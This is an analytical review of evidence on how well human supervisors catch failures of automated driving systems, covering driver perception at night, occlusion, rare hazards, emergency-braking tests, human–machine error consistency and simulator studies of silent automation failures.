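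Glare makes drivers respond later. Muttart and colleagues examined recordings of ordinary drivers who met deer on the road at night. When another vehicle was approaching, drivers responded at 69% of the distance at which they responded on an empty road, and the share who responded at all fell from 83% to 60%. These percentages come from few encounters, and the sample probably mixes several influences, because drivers in the same recordings responded earlier on unlit roads than on lit ones, the opposite of what closed-road tests show.

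### Expectation

Drivers recognise a pedestrian much sooner when they know one is coming. Muttart and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers hung a reflective ball in the path of approaching cars. When drivers knew about the ball, all of them identified it, at an average distance of 632 feet. When they didn't know, more than 70% failed to respond, and the rest responded at an average of less than 50 feet. Two-thirds of those who failed to respond said afterwards that they had seen the ball, so they had noticed it but couldn't tell what it was.

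In *The effects of expectancy, clothing reflectance, and detection criterion* (1985), drivers saw pedestrians from further away when they expected them. A reflective tag on an unexpected pedestrian helped significantly only if the driver had learned beforehand that such a tag meant a pedestrian.

A test in which drivers know what is coming overstates sight distance for several reasons. Drivers search the right part of the road, and they need less evidence because a pale smudge is enough when they already expect a pedestrian. They can also respond early on a test track without risk, whereas braking for nothing on a real road risks a collision from behind, so drivers there learn to wait. Wood and colleagues tried to reduce the problem by adding a second pedestrian elsewhere on the circuit, distracting tasks, and three laps on which one or both pedestrians were absent, but their drivers still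 knew that the task was to look for pedestrians.

It is harder to say how much this inflates the distances. Muttart and colleagues compared closed-road tests with data from the Second Strategic Highway Research Program (SHRP-2), which put cameras in the private cars of nearly 3,100 volunteers and recorded one to three years of normal driving. SHRP-2 drivers who met a deer at night were braking at 0.4 g at an average distance of about 82 feet. Closed-road tests with a deer or moose gave distances 1.7 to 4.9 times as long.

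These ratios probably exaggerate the effect. The SHRP-2 figure was measured when the car was already braking firmly. The researchers estimate that the drivers had recognised the deer about 39 feet earlier, which would reduce the ratios to roughly 1.2 and 3.3. The recordings also came from crashes and near crashes, so they leave out drivers who saw a deer early and slowed gently. And no driver can recognise a deer from far away if it bolts from the trees just ahead. Several of the researchers worked for firms that reconstruct crashes, where a short recognition distance can help a driver's defence. They reject the old rule of thumb that an unprepared driver sees a hazard at half the distance of a prepared one, because the ratio varies with the object and the test.

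Muttart and colleagues safely reproduced the limits of normal driving by seating people in a parked car behind a windscreen cover that turned clear for about 0.3 seconds, roughly one glance. They tested 36 people indoors and 12 on an unlit runway. Only about a fifth recognised a pedestrian dressed in black, at 98 feet indoors or 164 feet outdoors. Outdoors, people also reported objects in 13 of 80 trials when the road was empty, so they were probably still more ready to report a hazard than a real driver would be. The results closely matched the SHRP-2 deer encounters, but the researchers had adjusted the data for braking time before making the comparison, and a match for deer may not hold for pedestrians.

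Expectation affects response time even when people see the hazard. In *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, people watched road scenes in which a sound marked the start of a hazard. They responded in 0.28 seconds on average when every scene contained a hazard, and in 1.67 seconds when only half did. At 45 mph, a car travels 92 feet in the 1.4 seconds between those averages. The figures come from two separate experiments, so other differences may have contributed, and 0.28 seconds is so fast that people may have been reacting to the sound alone.

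A developer that tests its operators on a track, where they know hazards are coming, will therefore overestimate their catch rate. Anyone who estimates sight distance after a crash, as investigators did in the disputed Tempe case, also has to decide whether to assume a driver who knows where to look.

### Occlusion

When a parked van hides a pedestrian, the main problem is usually that the driver has almost no time left once the person appears, rather than that the person is hard to recognise. A pedestrian who steps out three feet to the side of the car's path, walking at four feet per second, will be in front of the car in three-quarters of a second, whatever the car's speed. At 45 mph, a car that will hit the pedestrian is 50 feet away when they appear, and at 25 mph it is 28 feet away. FHWA's mean driver needs 200 feet to stop from the higher speed and 80 feet from the lower one.

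Neither driver can stop in time, so a driver has to act before anyone appears. Slowing to 25 mph makes the impact far less violent, and leaving six feet instead of three doubles the available time to 1.5 seconds. An experienced driver might do both when passing a line of parked vans near a school.

There is only weak evidence that drivers consistently slow down for hazards they can't yet see. *Analysis of hazard perception characteristics based on driving behavior* compared overt hazards, which were in plain view, with covert ones, which were hidden at first. Drivers collided in 18.1% of the covert scenarios and 1.9% of the overt ones. Their average speeds were nearly identical, at 28.5 and 27.5 mph, and 43% were over the speed limit when they began to brake in the covert scenarios, compared with 45.7% in the overt ones. They also braked harder for covert hazards. The researchers took this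 as a sign that drivers perceived more risk, but a driver who sees a hazard late has to brake hard anyway. Drivers may have slowed briefly beside the obstruction without changing their average speed much, so these results don't rule out that some anticipated the hazard.

Hidden (covert) hazards also lengthen the time it takes to judge whether something will enter the car's path. In *Effects of hazard types on drivers' risk rating and hazard response*, response times depended mainly on driving experience when hazards were overt, but also on how risky drivers thought the hazards were when they were covert. The researchers suggest that drivers had too little time to watch a covert hazard develop and work out how likely a crash was. Because the study used clips of real driving, the two kinds of hazard may not have first appeared at the same distance, though the average time available did not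 differ significantly between them.

Estimates of how often pedestrians emerge from behind something vary widely. *Why Pedestrians (And Bicyclists) Die*, an essay by Green, cites an observational study in which pedestrians darted out from behind vehicles or buildings in 46% of near misses, but also research that attributes only 15% of collisions to people running into the road. The two figures are not directly comparable, and Green argues that pedestrians cause most collisions, which may have influenced his choice of studies. Where the higher figures apply, even an attentive person could not have prevented many of the collisions that a supervisor fails to prevent, given the car's speed. In those cases, the outcome depends on how fast the automation drives past a parked van, and a supervisor could help only by slowing the car before the pedestrian is visible.

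### Unusual road users and ambiguous objects

Drivers can look directly at an unusual road user and still fail to respond. Motorcycles are the best-studied case. *Drivers' Visual Search Behavior Toward Vulnerable Road Users at Junctions* summarises an experiment in which people watched clips of a car stopping at a junction and pressed a button when they thought it was safe to pull out. Experienced car drivers looked at approaching motorcycles for much less time than novices or drivers who also rode motorcycles. The researchers proposed that experienced drivers don't realise they are looking at a motorcycle and move their eyes on too soon. If so, the delay is in recognising the motorcycle, and experience can make it worse.

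*The 'Saw but Forgot' error* suggests that drivers may also notice a motorcycle but forget it before they pull out. At a simulated junction, researchers asked drivers to report the vehicles they had just seen approaching. When a driver failed to report a vehicle at all, it was a motorcycle in 70% of cases. But the researchers could not tell whether these drivers would have pulled out, and some may not have tried to remember a vehicle that they intended to let pass.

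Motorcycles are both small and uncommon, and either could explain why drivers miss them. A simulator experiment by Beanland and colleagues, described in *Taking prevalence effects on the road* (Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe, 2022), separated the two explanations. Some drivers met many motorcycles and few buses, while others met many buses and few motorcycles. Drivers were slower to detect whichever vehicle was rare, even when it was a bus.

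People also miss pedestrians who are standing in plain view. As *The Dynamic and Fragile Nature of Eyewitness Memory Formation* recounts, Pammer and colleagues showed people photographs taken from inside a car, each for 1.5 seconds, and asked whether the road looked safe to drive on. They had added an unexpected person to one picture. One in ten viewers did not report a child running towards the road, and more than half did not report an adult or child standing close beside it. Movement towards the road seems to attract attention, while a person standing still may not register as a hazard until they step out. However, a photograph cannot show someone stepping out, and a driver would usually have more than one look.

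This may partly explain why drivers in collisions so often report that somebody came out of nowhere. *The illusion of absence* compares the experience to a magic trick in which an object seems to appear from thin air. The person was there all along, but the driver had the impression that the road was empty. Drivers also have a motive to describe a collision this way, so their accounts alone can't show how often the illusion occurs.

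A driver who notices debris or another ambiguous object may still not know whether to brake. In the shutter experiment by Muttart and colleagues, a reflective licence plate shone brightly in the headlights, yet only a fifth of the participants recognised it, and some thought it was off the road. Its brightness made it easy to detect but not to identify. A parked trailer with only one reflector visible would present the same difficulty.

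Small, dull objects are hard to detect. Graf and Krebs used a small carton, a car muffler and a rabbit skin as well as the pedestrian model, and unwarned drivers detected them later at night than by day. In the SHRP-2 recordings, drivers were braking firmly for small animals only when they were about 40 feet away, or 0.6 seconds at 45 mph. Some of that delay may have been deliberate, since many people won't brake hard for a squirrel.

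### Rare hazards

Kosovicheva and colleagues tested whether people miss hazards more often when hazards are rare, as they do with weapons in luggage scans. They recruited licensed drivers aged 20 to 35 online and showed them clips from real dashboard cameras, each lasting a third of a second. After each clip, the drivers reported whether it showed a situation that needed an immediate response. The clips covered many kinds of road and weather, by day and night, and included pedestrians, animals and braking cars.

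In the first experiment, 16 drivers each took part in two sessions. They missed 18.2% of the hazards in the session where half the clips contained one, and 39.7% in the session where 4% did. In a later experiment with 32 drivers, the miss rate rose from 36.6% when 10% of the clips contained a hazard to 56.9% when 1% did, though the last figure is based on only five hazards per driver. Half of these drivers had read a warning that people tend to miss rare events and should look out for them, but it made no significant difference.

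The researchers wanted to know whether drivers became worse at telling hazards from ordinary traffic or just less willing to report one. Signal detection theory separates the two by using the hit rate, H, which is the share of hazards that people report, and the false-alarm rate, F, which is the share of harmless clips that they wrongly call hazardous:

Sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Criterion: c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

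The function z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. A higher d′ means that people tell the two kinds of clip apart better, and a higher c means that they need more evidence before they report a hazard. When hazards became rare, the drivers' d′ did not change significantly (2.31 to 2.53), but their c rose from 0.24 to 0.99 and their false alarms fell from 8.6% to 1.4%.

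Being stricter about what counts as a hazard is reasonable when almost every alarm is false, which may be why a warning alone didn't change it. The shift also depended on feedback. When the researchers stopped telling drivers after each clip whether they had been right, the miss rates were 26.6% with rare hazards and 23.6% with common ones, a difference that was not significant. Real driving lies between the two conditions. Drivers don't learn that they have missed a hazard unless it nearly causes a crash, but they find out at once when they brake for nothing. Kosovicheva and colleagues suggest that this kind of feedback may make drivers less likely to respond to real hazards.

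Song and Wolfe (2024), in *Highly dangerous road hazards are not immune from the low prevalence effect*, reanalysed the same data to see whether the most dangerous hazards escape the effect. They used ratings of each clip, from very safe to very hazardous, by another 48 drivers. In the original experiment, rarity raised the miss rate by 32 percentage points for the least hazardous quarter of the hazard clips and by 12 points for the most hazardous quarter. Because drivers missed few of the most hazardous clips to begin with, 12 points still meant at least twice as many misses. But the effect in that quarter was statistically significant in only one of the five experiments, so the title is somewhat stronger than the data support. Danger seems to protect against misses, though not completely.

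The miss rates themselves are a poor measure of how often drivers miss hazards on the road. A person watching a clip doesn't steer, has nothing at stake and sees a small, evenly lit picture, which can't reproduce the contrast between headlights and an unlit road. The researchers also cut each clip just before the filming driver visibly reacted, to avoid giving the hazard away, so the test included only hazards that driver had noticed. A third of a second allows only one glance, whereas a driver normally gets several.

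Repeated glances help less than they would if each were an independent chance, because a hazard that is hard to see in one glance is usually hard to see in the next. With independent glances, a driver who misses 40% of hazards in one glance would miss 16% after two and about 6% after three. Even when a second glance succeeds, the car has travelled at least another 22 feet at 45 mph. The tendency to miss more hazards when they are rare is more likely to carry over to real roads than any single percentage. But hazards on real roads are much rarer than one clip in a hundred, and no video experiment can run for the thousands of uneventful miles that a supervisor may drive.

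Rarity can also link the supervisor's failures to those of the automation. If hazards are rare overall and a driver therefore needs more evidence before responding to any of them, the average miss rate rises, but not necessarily most where the software is weakest. Beanland's result is more worrying because drivers were slower to detect the particular kind of vehicle that was rare. Edge cases are rare, so drivers may seldom have met the objects that developers have seldom recorded.

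## Tests of perception software in the same scenes

The experiments on drivers give a rough outline of the supervisor's difficulty function, h(x). Shared difficulty also depends on the automation's difficulty function, a(x), but developers seldom publish failure rates by scene for a complete driving system. The nearest public substitutes are track tests of automatic emergency braking, crash records of cars that have it, and laboratory comparisons of people and software on the same pictures. Emergency braking is much simpler than robotaxi software, so its results are a better guide to which scenes are hard than to how often a current robotaxi would fail in them.

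### How sensors respond to hard scenes

A camera, like an eye, collects light that objects reflect. On an unlit road most of that light comes from the car's own headlights, so a pedestrian in dark clothes beyond their reach barely shows up in the picture. The camera can compensate with a longer exposure, which blurs moving objects, or by amplifying the signal, which adds noise. Too much light is also a problem, because a low sun or oncoming headlights can saturate part of the picture and hide whatever is there. Fog scatters light on its way to the lens, so distant objects lose contrast, as they do for a driver.

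Lidar measures distance by firing pulses of infrared light and timing their echoes. It supplies its own light, so it can work slightly better at night, when no sunlight adds noise. Dark clothes may still shorten its range by returning a weaker echo, and fog scatters the pulses much as it scatters headlight beams.

Radar sends out radio waves about four millimetres long. Fog droplets are typically more than a hundred times smaller, so the waves pass through with little loss, and neither darkness nor glare affects them. Radar also directly measures how fast an object is approaching. But it measures an object's side-to-side position only coarsely, and a person returns a much fainter echo than a car. The echo from a stopped car can resemble one from a metal sign or a bridge, so designers often make the software give less weight to stationary echoes to keep the car from braking for every overhead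 sign.

| Condition | Driver's eye | Camera | Lidar | Radar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darkness | Needs headlights or streetlights | Needs headlights or streetlights | Little affected | Unaffected |
| Glare | Loses contrast and takes time to recover | Can lose part of the picture | Slightly affected by direct sun | Unaffected |
| Fog | Loses contrast with distance | Loses contrast with distance | Loses range | Little affected |
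| Occlusion | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked | Mostly blocked |

Darkness is a shared difficulty for the driver and the automation mainly in cars that depend on cameras. Fog is a wider problem because it weakens the eye, the camera and the lidar together. Radar still works in fog, but it may not distinguish a pedestrian from a post. Occlusion affects the driver and every sensor, although a sensor at a front corner of the car may see past an obstruction slightly before the driver does.

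Software can react faster than a driver when someone steps out from behind a van. In the earlier example, a pedestrian steps out three feet to the side of the path of a car doing 25 mph, about 28 feet ahead of it. A driver who takes 0.75 seconds to start braking hits the pedestrian at full speed. If the software needs 0.4 seconds and then brakes at 1 g, the car hits the pedestrian at about 15 mph. But if the software misses the pedestrian, the catch rate is zero unless the supervisor has already slowed the car.

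### Emergency braking by day and night

Automatic emergency braking applies the brakes when a collision is imminent and the driver hasn't reacted. Many of these systems combine a camera with radar. *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (American Automobile Association, 2025) describes tests in which four cars approached an adult-sized dummy at 25 mph as it walked across their path. The night runs used low beams on a track with no street lighting. The test driver lifted off the accelerator after a warning but never touched the brake. The table shows how many runs ended without a collision.

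| Car | Day, ordinary clothing | Night, ordinary clothing | Night, high-visibility clothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 Honda Accord | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| 2025 Toyota Camry | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| 2025 Chevrolet Malibu | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| 2025 Tesla Model 3 | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| All four | 18 of 20 | 12 of 20 | 13 of 20 |

When AAA ran the same night test in 2019, older versions of these models hit the dummy in all 16 runs, and none braked or gave a warning. The newer cars did much better, but they differed a great deal from one another. The Camry warned its driver at an average of 72 feet by day and 73 feet by night. The Accord warned at 59 feet by day, but at night it gave no warning in two runs and averaged only 31 feet in the other three. In the earlier formula, the Accord's difficulty function is steep between day and night, while the Camry's is flat,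 at least in this scene and at this speed, so darkness would add nothing to the covariance for the Camry.

Five runs are too few to rank the cars precisely. The Tesla did slightly better at night than by day, probably because of how it brakes rather than what it detected. By day it warned the driver every time but never applied its emergency brakes. It slowed only because an electric car recovers energy from its wheels when the driver lifts off the accelerator, which was enough to avoid the dummy in three runs. The Tesla's results still matter because it relies on cameras alone and avoided the dummy in nine of its ten night runs. Cameras can be enough in the dark at 25 mph, when a car can stop within the range of its headlights.

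An attentive driver would probably also do fairly well in this test. The average driver in the experiments described earlier saw a dark-clothed pedestrian on the right at 150 feet, and FHWA's mean driver can stop from 25 mph in 80 feet. So a supervisor who was watching could have prevented many of the collisions that the Accord and Malibu did not prevent. At 45 mph the mean driver needs 200 feet to stop, and most drivers can't see that pedestrian from so far away. A car that depends on cameras is also limited by how far its headlights reach, although it may brake a second or so sooner once it detects someone. The scene may therefore get harder for both the software and the supervisor as speed rises, even if it is fairly easy for both at 25 mph.

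Crash records point to a stronger link than the recent track tests do. *Pedestrian crash avoidance systems cut crashes* (2022), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), reports that cars with emergency braking for pedestrians had 27% fewer pedestrian crashes than cars without it, but that there was no difference at night on roads without streetlights. A summary of the same research by the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia, based on nearly 1,500 police-reported crashes, puts the reduction in injury crashes at 32% in daylight and 33% under artificial lighting.

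These figures are in effect a catch rate with the roles reversed. The person drives and the software is the backup, so the reduction roughly measures the share of drivers' failures that the software corrected. It corrected about a third of them on lit roads. On dark roads, where drivers themselves see pedestrians late, the researchers detected no such effect. Shared difficulty would produce this pattern, and the evidence comes from real collisions rather than track tests with a dummy.

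Speed may explain some of the gap, because unlit roads tend to be faster and a braking system that detects a pedestrian at the same distance has less time to stop at higher speed. The data also come from cars on the road before 2022, most of which performed poorly at night. IIHS's *Few vehicles excel in new nighttime test of pedestrian autobrake* (2022) reports that only four of 23 vehicles earned the highest rating in the institute's first test of braking in the dark, and more than half earned the basic rating or no credit. AAA's results suggest that newer cars would show a smaller gap, though confirming this will take several years of crash data.

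The failures on dark roads matter out of proportion to the amount of driving done there. IIHS's *Regulators should require pedestrian AEB that works in the dark* (2022) reports that more than a third of fatal pedestrian crashes happen at night on unlit roads.

### Reflective clothing

Reflective strips on a pedestrian's joints make a scene much easier for people but can make it harder for software, which is a rare combination. In the closed-road experiment by Wood and colleagues, drivers recognised a pedestrian from nearly twice as far away when the strips were added to a reflective vest.

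*A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance* (Kidd and Spivey, 2024) tested a similar pattern on three 2023 cars. Each car approached a dummy crossing the road at 25 mph, on an unlit road or with one of two levels of added lighting. The dummy wore black clothes, white clothes, a reflective jacket, or black clothes with reflective strips on the limbs and joints. The table gives the average speed reduction with low beams, using figures from IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025). A reduction of 100% means the car stopped in time. The federal government recommends 20 lux for crosswalks.

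| Car | Road lighting | Black clothes | White clothes | Reflective jacket | Reflective strips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda CR-V | None | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Honda CR-V | 20 lux | 39% | 62% | 0% | 0% |
| Mazda CX-5 | None | 30% | 38% | 53% | 0% |
| Mazda CX-5 | 20 lux | 84% | 32% | 62% | 0% |
| Subaru Forester | None | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Subaru Forester | 20 lux | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

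The effect of reflective strips was clearest in the Mazda. On a well-lit crosswalk, it lost 84% of its speed before reaching a dummy in plain black clothes but didn't slow at all when the dummy wore strips. On an unlit road with its low beams on, the Honda didn't slow for any kind of clothing. With 20 lux of light, it slowed for black clothes but not for anything reflective. The Subaru stopped in every trial except one, in which the dummy wore strips under 10 lux of light, and even then it lost 82% of its speed. The other two cars' failures are therefore avoidable.

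Kidd and Spivey conclude that the hardware may be inadequate or the detection algorithms "too brittle" to cope with how pedestrians look at night. IIHS says that nobody yet knows why the strips caused trouble. One plausible explanation is that the software learned from pictures in which few people look like a set of bright moving lines, which more training examples might fix. Another is that glare from the strips hides the outline of the body, which might require a better camera.

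AAA got mixed results when it dressed the dummy in the fluorescent shirt and trousers with reflective bands that road workers wear. By day the clothing made no car perform worse. At night the Malibu and the Tesla avoided the dummy more often than when it wore ordinary clothes. The Accord gave no warning in five runs, down from three warnings with ordinary clothes. The Accord's difference could be chance, but the CR-V, another Honda, also failed to respond to a reflective jacket.

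A road worker in reflective clothing is close to an ideal case for supervision. If the car fails to slow, an attentive supervisor may have seen the worker many seconds earlier. Reflective clothing raises the automation's difficulty function and lowers the supervisor's, which reduces their covariance, possibly below zero. The supervisor still has to be watching and notice that the car isn't responding.

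On the unlit road, the Honda's braking failed regardless of clothing, so its failures included both pedestrians a driver would see early and those a driver would see late. Its difficulty function is flat across clothing types, at a very high level. The driver's chance of catching these failures is therefore the driver's average chance over all the pedestrians on the road. A better system that failed only for dark clothes would leave its supervisor with a lower catch rate, even though far fewer failures would reach a pedestrian.

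### Rare hazards and odd objects

Most perception software learns from examples that people have labelled. It tends to do well on things that appear thousands of times in its training data and worse on those that appear only a few times, which engineers call the long tail. Developers have hoped that models trained on huge collections of pictures, text or video would handle the long tail better, since those collections cover far more than driving.

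Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026) tested this hope in *ReactBench-AD* with six recent research models that turn camera images into a planned path. Four build on models of pictures and text, and two on models that generate video. The researchers took 4,273 real driving scenes and added a crossing pedestrian, a standing pedestrian or a stationary car to the images. They placed the object at the point that the car's front bumper had actually reached between half a second and two seconds later. Only the object and its shadow were added to the images, so the object must have caused any change in the planned path.

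A general-purpose detector found the inserted objects in 99.3% of the edited front-camera images, but the driving models mostly planned to drive into them. The lowest share of unsafe plans was 62%, for one of the stronger models with a standing pedestrian two seconds ahead. For four of the six models, adding a pedestrian to the image raised the share of safe plans by at most about two percentage points.

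The two stronger models write out their reasoning before they produce a path. Their text usually mentioned the inserted pedestrian, but the path mostly didn't change to match. The text described the stationary car as stationary in only 33% of cases for one model and 24% for the other. Theodoridis and colleagues suggest that training had biased the models towards treating the car ahead as moving.

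This resembles the failures of drivers who see an unexpected object and still don't respond, but the remedy differs. Warning drivers that people miss rare events didn't help in Kosovicheva and colleagues' study. Brief extra training on edited scenes, however, taught one of the six models to brake hard. The effect carried over to objects not used in training and to fully real scenes, with little loss in ordinary driving performance. A developer can apply such training to every car in a fleet at once.

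These results are weak evidence of how often products on the road fail. The models are research systems, and the benchmark scored a single four-second plan. A real car revises its plan several times a second, so it could still brake late. The cars were also moving at no more than 25 mph. At 25 mph, a pedestrian two seconds ahead is 73 feet away, slightly less than FHWA's average driver needs to stop. A supervisor would easily recognise most of these hazards but would have to brake at once, without waiting to see whether the car would.

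The high detection rate doesn't show that software can handle odd objects either. People and cars are among the most common objects in training data, and here only their positions were unusual. A mattress, an overturned trailer or an animal might be much harder to detect. Theodoridis and colleagues cite Fail2Drive, a simulator benchmark that pairs familiar routes with versions containing changes such as unfamiliar obstacles. Fail2Drive reports consistent drops in performance, but simulated pictures differ from real ones, so the drops may not be the same size on real roads.

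People and software find rare hazards hard for partly different reasons. Software has had few examples to learn from, while people can usually recognise the hazard, such as a sofa in the fast lane, but don't expect it. So a rare object can be hard for the software and easy for an alert supervisor, particularly if it is large and well lit. It is more likely to be hard for both if it is also small, dark or partly hidden.

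The need to limit false alarms contributes to both driver and software failures. Drivers demand more evidence when hazards are rare. Developers set a threshold for braking, and at any given threshold, the share of alarms that are false grows as real emergencies become rarer. Uber's one-second delay before emergency braking was an extreme response to this problem. A faint or ambiguous object may fall below both the car's threshold and the driver's, even when both have some evidence of it.

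### Comparing errors on the same pictures

The most direct way to measure shared difficulty is to show people and software the same pictures and check whether they fail on the same ones. Early comparisons only counted errors. *How Far are We from Solving Pedestrian Detection?* (2016) found that the best pedestrian detectors made ten times as many errors as a human baseline on a standard set of street images. That gap measures how much worse the software was overall, but it doesn't show whether the software failed on the same pictures as people.

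Counting agreement doesn't solve the problem either. Two observers who are each right 95% of the time must agree on at least 90% of pictures, in the sense that both are right or both are wrong, even if their mistakes never overlap. *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021) uses this example to explain why a comparison has to allow for accuracy. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, had proposed a measure that does so, called error consistency. If two observers have accuracies p and q and make their mistakes independently, the agreement to expect is:

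Expected agreement = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

Error consistency, written κ, is the agreement beyond this as a share of the most there could be:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Two observers who are each 95% accurate would be expected to agree on 90.5% of pictures by chance. If they actually agree on 95%, κ is 0.045 / 0.095, or about 0.47. κ is 0 when their errors coincide only as often as chance would produce, 1 when they are always right or wrong together, and negative when each tends to succeed where the other fails.

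In one of their experiments, people and image-recognition networks named objects in pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. People saw each picture for 200 milliseconds. The κ between people and ResNet-50, a widely used network, was 0.068, barely above chance. It was 0.331 between one person and another, and 0.711 between ResNet-50 and a second network of a different design, so on these pictures a person would have been a far better backup for a network than another network would.

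Other studies also found that people and software had different weaknesses. *Human and AI Perceptual Differences in Image Classification Errors* (2023) grouped pictures by how much 13 classifiers agreed on them, and found that human accuracy was only slightly related to that agreement. *LAION-C* (2025), a benchmark of distorted pictures, reports κ values of 0.15 to 0.45 between people and models.

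Some recent models make mistakes much more like people's. *More Accurate, Less Human* (Athreya and Malladi, 2026) tested 45 models on 80 black silhouettes of objects such as bicycles, dogs and trucks, and compared the results with those of ten people. The average consistency (κ) between two people was 0.489. Of the 45 models, 34 were more accurate than the people, but only four of those reached the human level of consistency, with the highest values between 0.54 and 0.59. The other 30 had a median κ of about 0.38. A model that is more accurate than people can therefore make quite different mistakes, or still fail on the pictures they find hardest.

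The rise from 0.068 to nearly 0.6 is not clear evidence of a trend, because the pictures differ. Silhouettes give software only shape to use, which people also use, while shape and texture conflict in the 2020 pictures. Athreya and Malladi found large differences between models of similar accuracy, which they attribute to how the models were trained. The samples are also small. Among the ten people who saw the silhouettes, κ for individual pairs ranged from 0.15 to 0.81. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) focuses on how uncertain such comparisons are.

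The measure connects directly to the catch rate. Athreya and Malladi show that κ is a rescaled covariance between whether the model is right on a picture and the share of people who are right on it:

κ = 2 × covariance / (1 − expected agreement)

The covariance of two successes equals that of the two corresponding failures, so this is the same Cov(a, h) as in the formula for the catch rate. Suppose that a model names 80% of silhouettes correctly and people name 72%, which was roughly the average for the ten people. If their errors were independent, people would be right on 72% of the silhouettes that the model got wrong. With the same accuracies, they would be right on 66% of those silhouettes if κ were 0.068 and on only 21% if κ were 0.55, because more of their errors would coincide with the model's.

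However, a low κ can mislead when the software is highly accurate. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (2026) points out that κ must approach zero as a model's accuracy nears 100%, because few errors are left to overlap. Suppose the software fails on one picture in 1,000 and people fail on 5%. If people fail on every picture that defeats the software, the catch rate is zero, but κ is only 0.037. If the errors are independent, the catch rate is 95% and κ is 0. A developer could therefore report a κ of 0.03 as proof that software and supervisors fail differently when the supervisor catches less than a quarter of the software's failures. Safety work needs to measure the catch rate directly on the software's failures.

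None of these comparisons used road scenes, and naming a silhouette is very different from judging whether a dim shape will step into the road. They show that whether people and software make similar errors depends on the model and the pictures. They can't be used to estimate how similar those errors would be in night driving.

### How far the difficulties overlap

The table shows the results for drivers and software in each of the four kinds of hard scene, but real scenes often combine these kinds, as when someone pushes an unlit bicycle across a dark road.

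| Hard scene | Where the difficulties coincide | Where they diverge | How good the evidence is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darkness | Drivers see dark-clothed pedestrians late on unlit roads, and older emergency braking didn't reduce crashes there | Lidar and radar need no street lighting, some newer cars brake as well by night as by day, and reflective strips help drivers but can defeat software | Fairly good for emergency braking, from track tests and crash records, but the tests were at 25 mph and the crash data cover older cars |
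| Occlusion | A van blocks the eye, cameras and lidar alike, and leaves too little time for a supervisor to correct a failure | Software can brake sooner once the person appears, and a well-placed sensor may have an earlier view | The geometry is certain, but there is little direct comparison of drivers and software |
| Unusual road users | People and software both respond poorly to things they rarely meet on the road | People can draw on knowledge from outside driving, while developers can correct software with extra training | Moderate for each separately, but the experiments used different scenes |
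| Ambiguous objects | Faint evidence can fall below the threshold at which either would brake | People can recognise many objects that are missing from the training data, and models vary widely in how closely their errors match people's | Weak, because the direct comparisons used laboratory pictures |

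## Experiments with drivers supervising automation that fails silently

In a handful of experiments, drivers supervise automation that fails silently: the car gives no warning and carries on as if the road were clear. The researchers decide when it fails, so the driver has to catch every staged failure. The share that drivers correct in time therefore directly measures the catch rate, at least for the scenes the researchers chose.

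### Steering towards a motorcycle

George, Suryana and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, tested 24 people in a simulator with a virtual-reality headset and a steering wheel that could push back against their hands. The car travelled at a fixed 31 mph along a two-lane rural road and overtook slower vehicles despite oncoming traffic. In every automated run, it followed a recorded path that cut across a motorcyclist, as if the software had not detected the motorcycle. The drivers had no pedals, so they could avoid the collision only by steering.

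Each driver did four runs in each of two control modes. Under haptic shared control, the driver and the automation steer together, and the driver continually corrects the car. Under traded control, the automation steers alone until the driver pushes hard enough to take over. Drivers reacted sooner under shared control, by 1.33 standard deviations, and kept a slightly larger margin from the motorcyclist. Part of the difference in reaction time may come from the measurement, because George and colleagues marked the driver's response with a different signal in each mode.

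These drivers had several advantages over a real supervisor. The researchers had told them that the system was unfinished and might cause collisions, and after a run or two they must have expected a failure. They could also see the failure begin, because the wheel started to turn towards the motorcycle. *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures* covers another kind of steering failure, graded by how soon the car would leave the road if the driver did nothing. In both cases the car moves in a way that looks wrong, whereas a car that has not detected a pedestrian keeps going straight, as it would on an empty road.

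George and colleagues found that drivers rated their control higher in runs where they had reacted later, the opposite of what the team expected. A developer therefore can't rely on asking its operators whether they feel in control.

### Displays of what the software perceives

A display might make a silent failure visible. *From Awareness to Intent* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 48 drivers in a simulator that projected graphics onto the view ahead. One group saw coloured boxes around the objects the software had detected, another saw the path the car planned to follow over the next three to five seconds, a third saw both, and a fourth saw neither.

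Each driver practised with one silent failure, then encountered six on a loop through a simulated town. In one of the six, a pedestrian stepped out from behind a parked car, and in another, a parked car pulled out into the lane. No alarm sounded, but a driver with a display could notice that the hazard had no box around it or that the planned path ran through the hazard.

Drivers never took over in 32 of 218 events, or about 15%. They would probably have prevented fewer than the remaining 85% of collisions, because Wang and colleagues counted any takeover as a success and paused the simulator at that moment. On average, drivers took over 1.1 seconds before the collision, or about 1.3 seconds if that average counts missed events as zero. A car braking at 0.7 g from 30 mph needs about as much road to stop as it covers in one second at that speed, and from 45 mph it needs about one and a half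 seconds' worth. Many of these takeovers would therefore have left barely enough room to stop, although steering around a hazard can take less.

The displays didn't clearly increase the number of takeovers. Drivers who saw the boxes rated their situation awareness 0.6 points higher than drivers with no display, against an average of 5.2. The planned path mainly increased trust, which is a doubtful benefit when the system is about to fail. Trust rose by 16 points when the path was shown alone and 21 points when it was shown with the boxes, against an average of 46.

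Wang and colleagues argue that displays improve takeovers indirectly, by making drivers more aware. Their statistical model fits this explanation, but drivers rated their awareness after each event, when they already knew whether they had caught the hazard. For the planned path alone, the model also estimated a direct loss about as large as the gain through awareness, though the loss could be due to chance.

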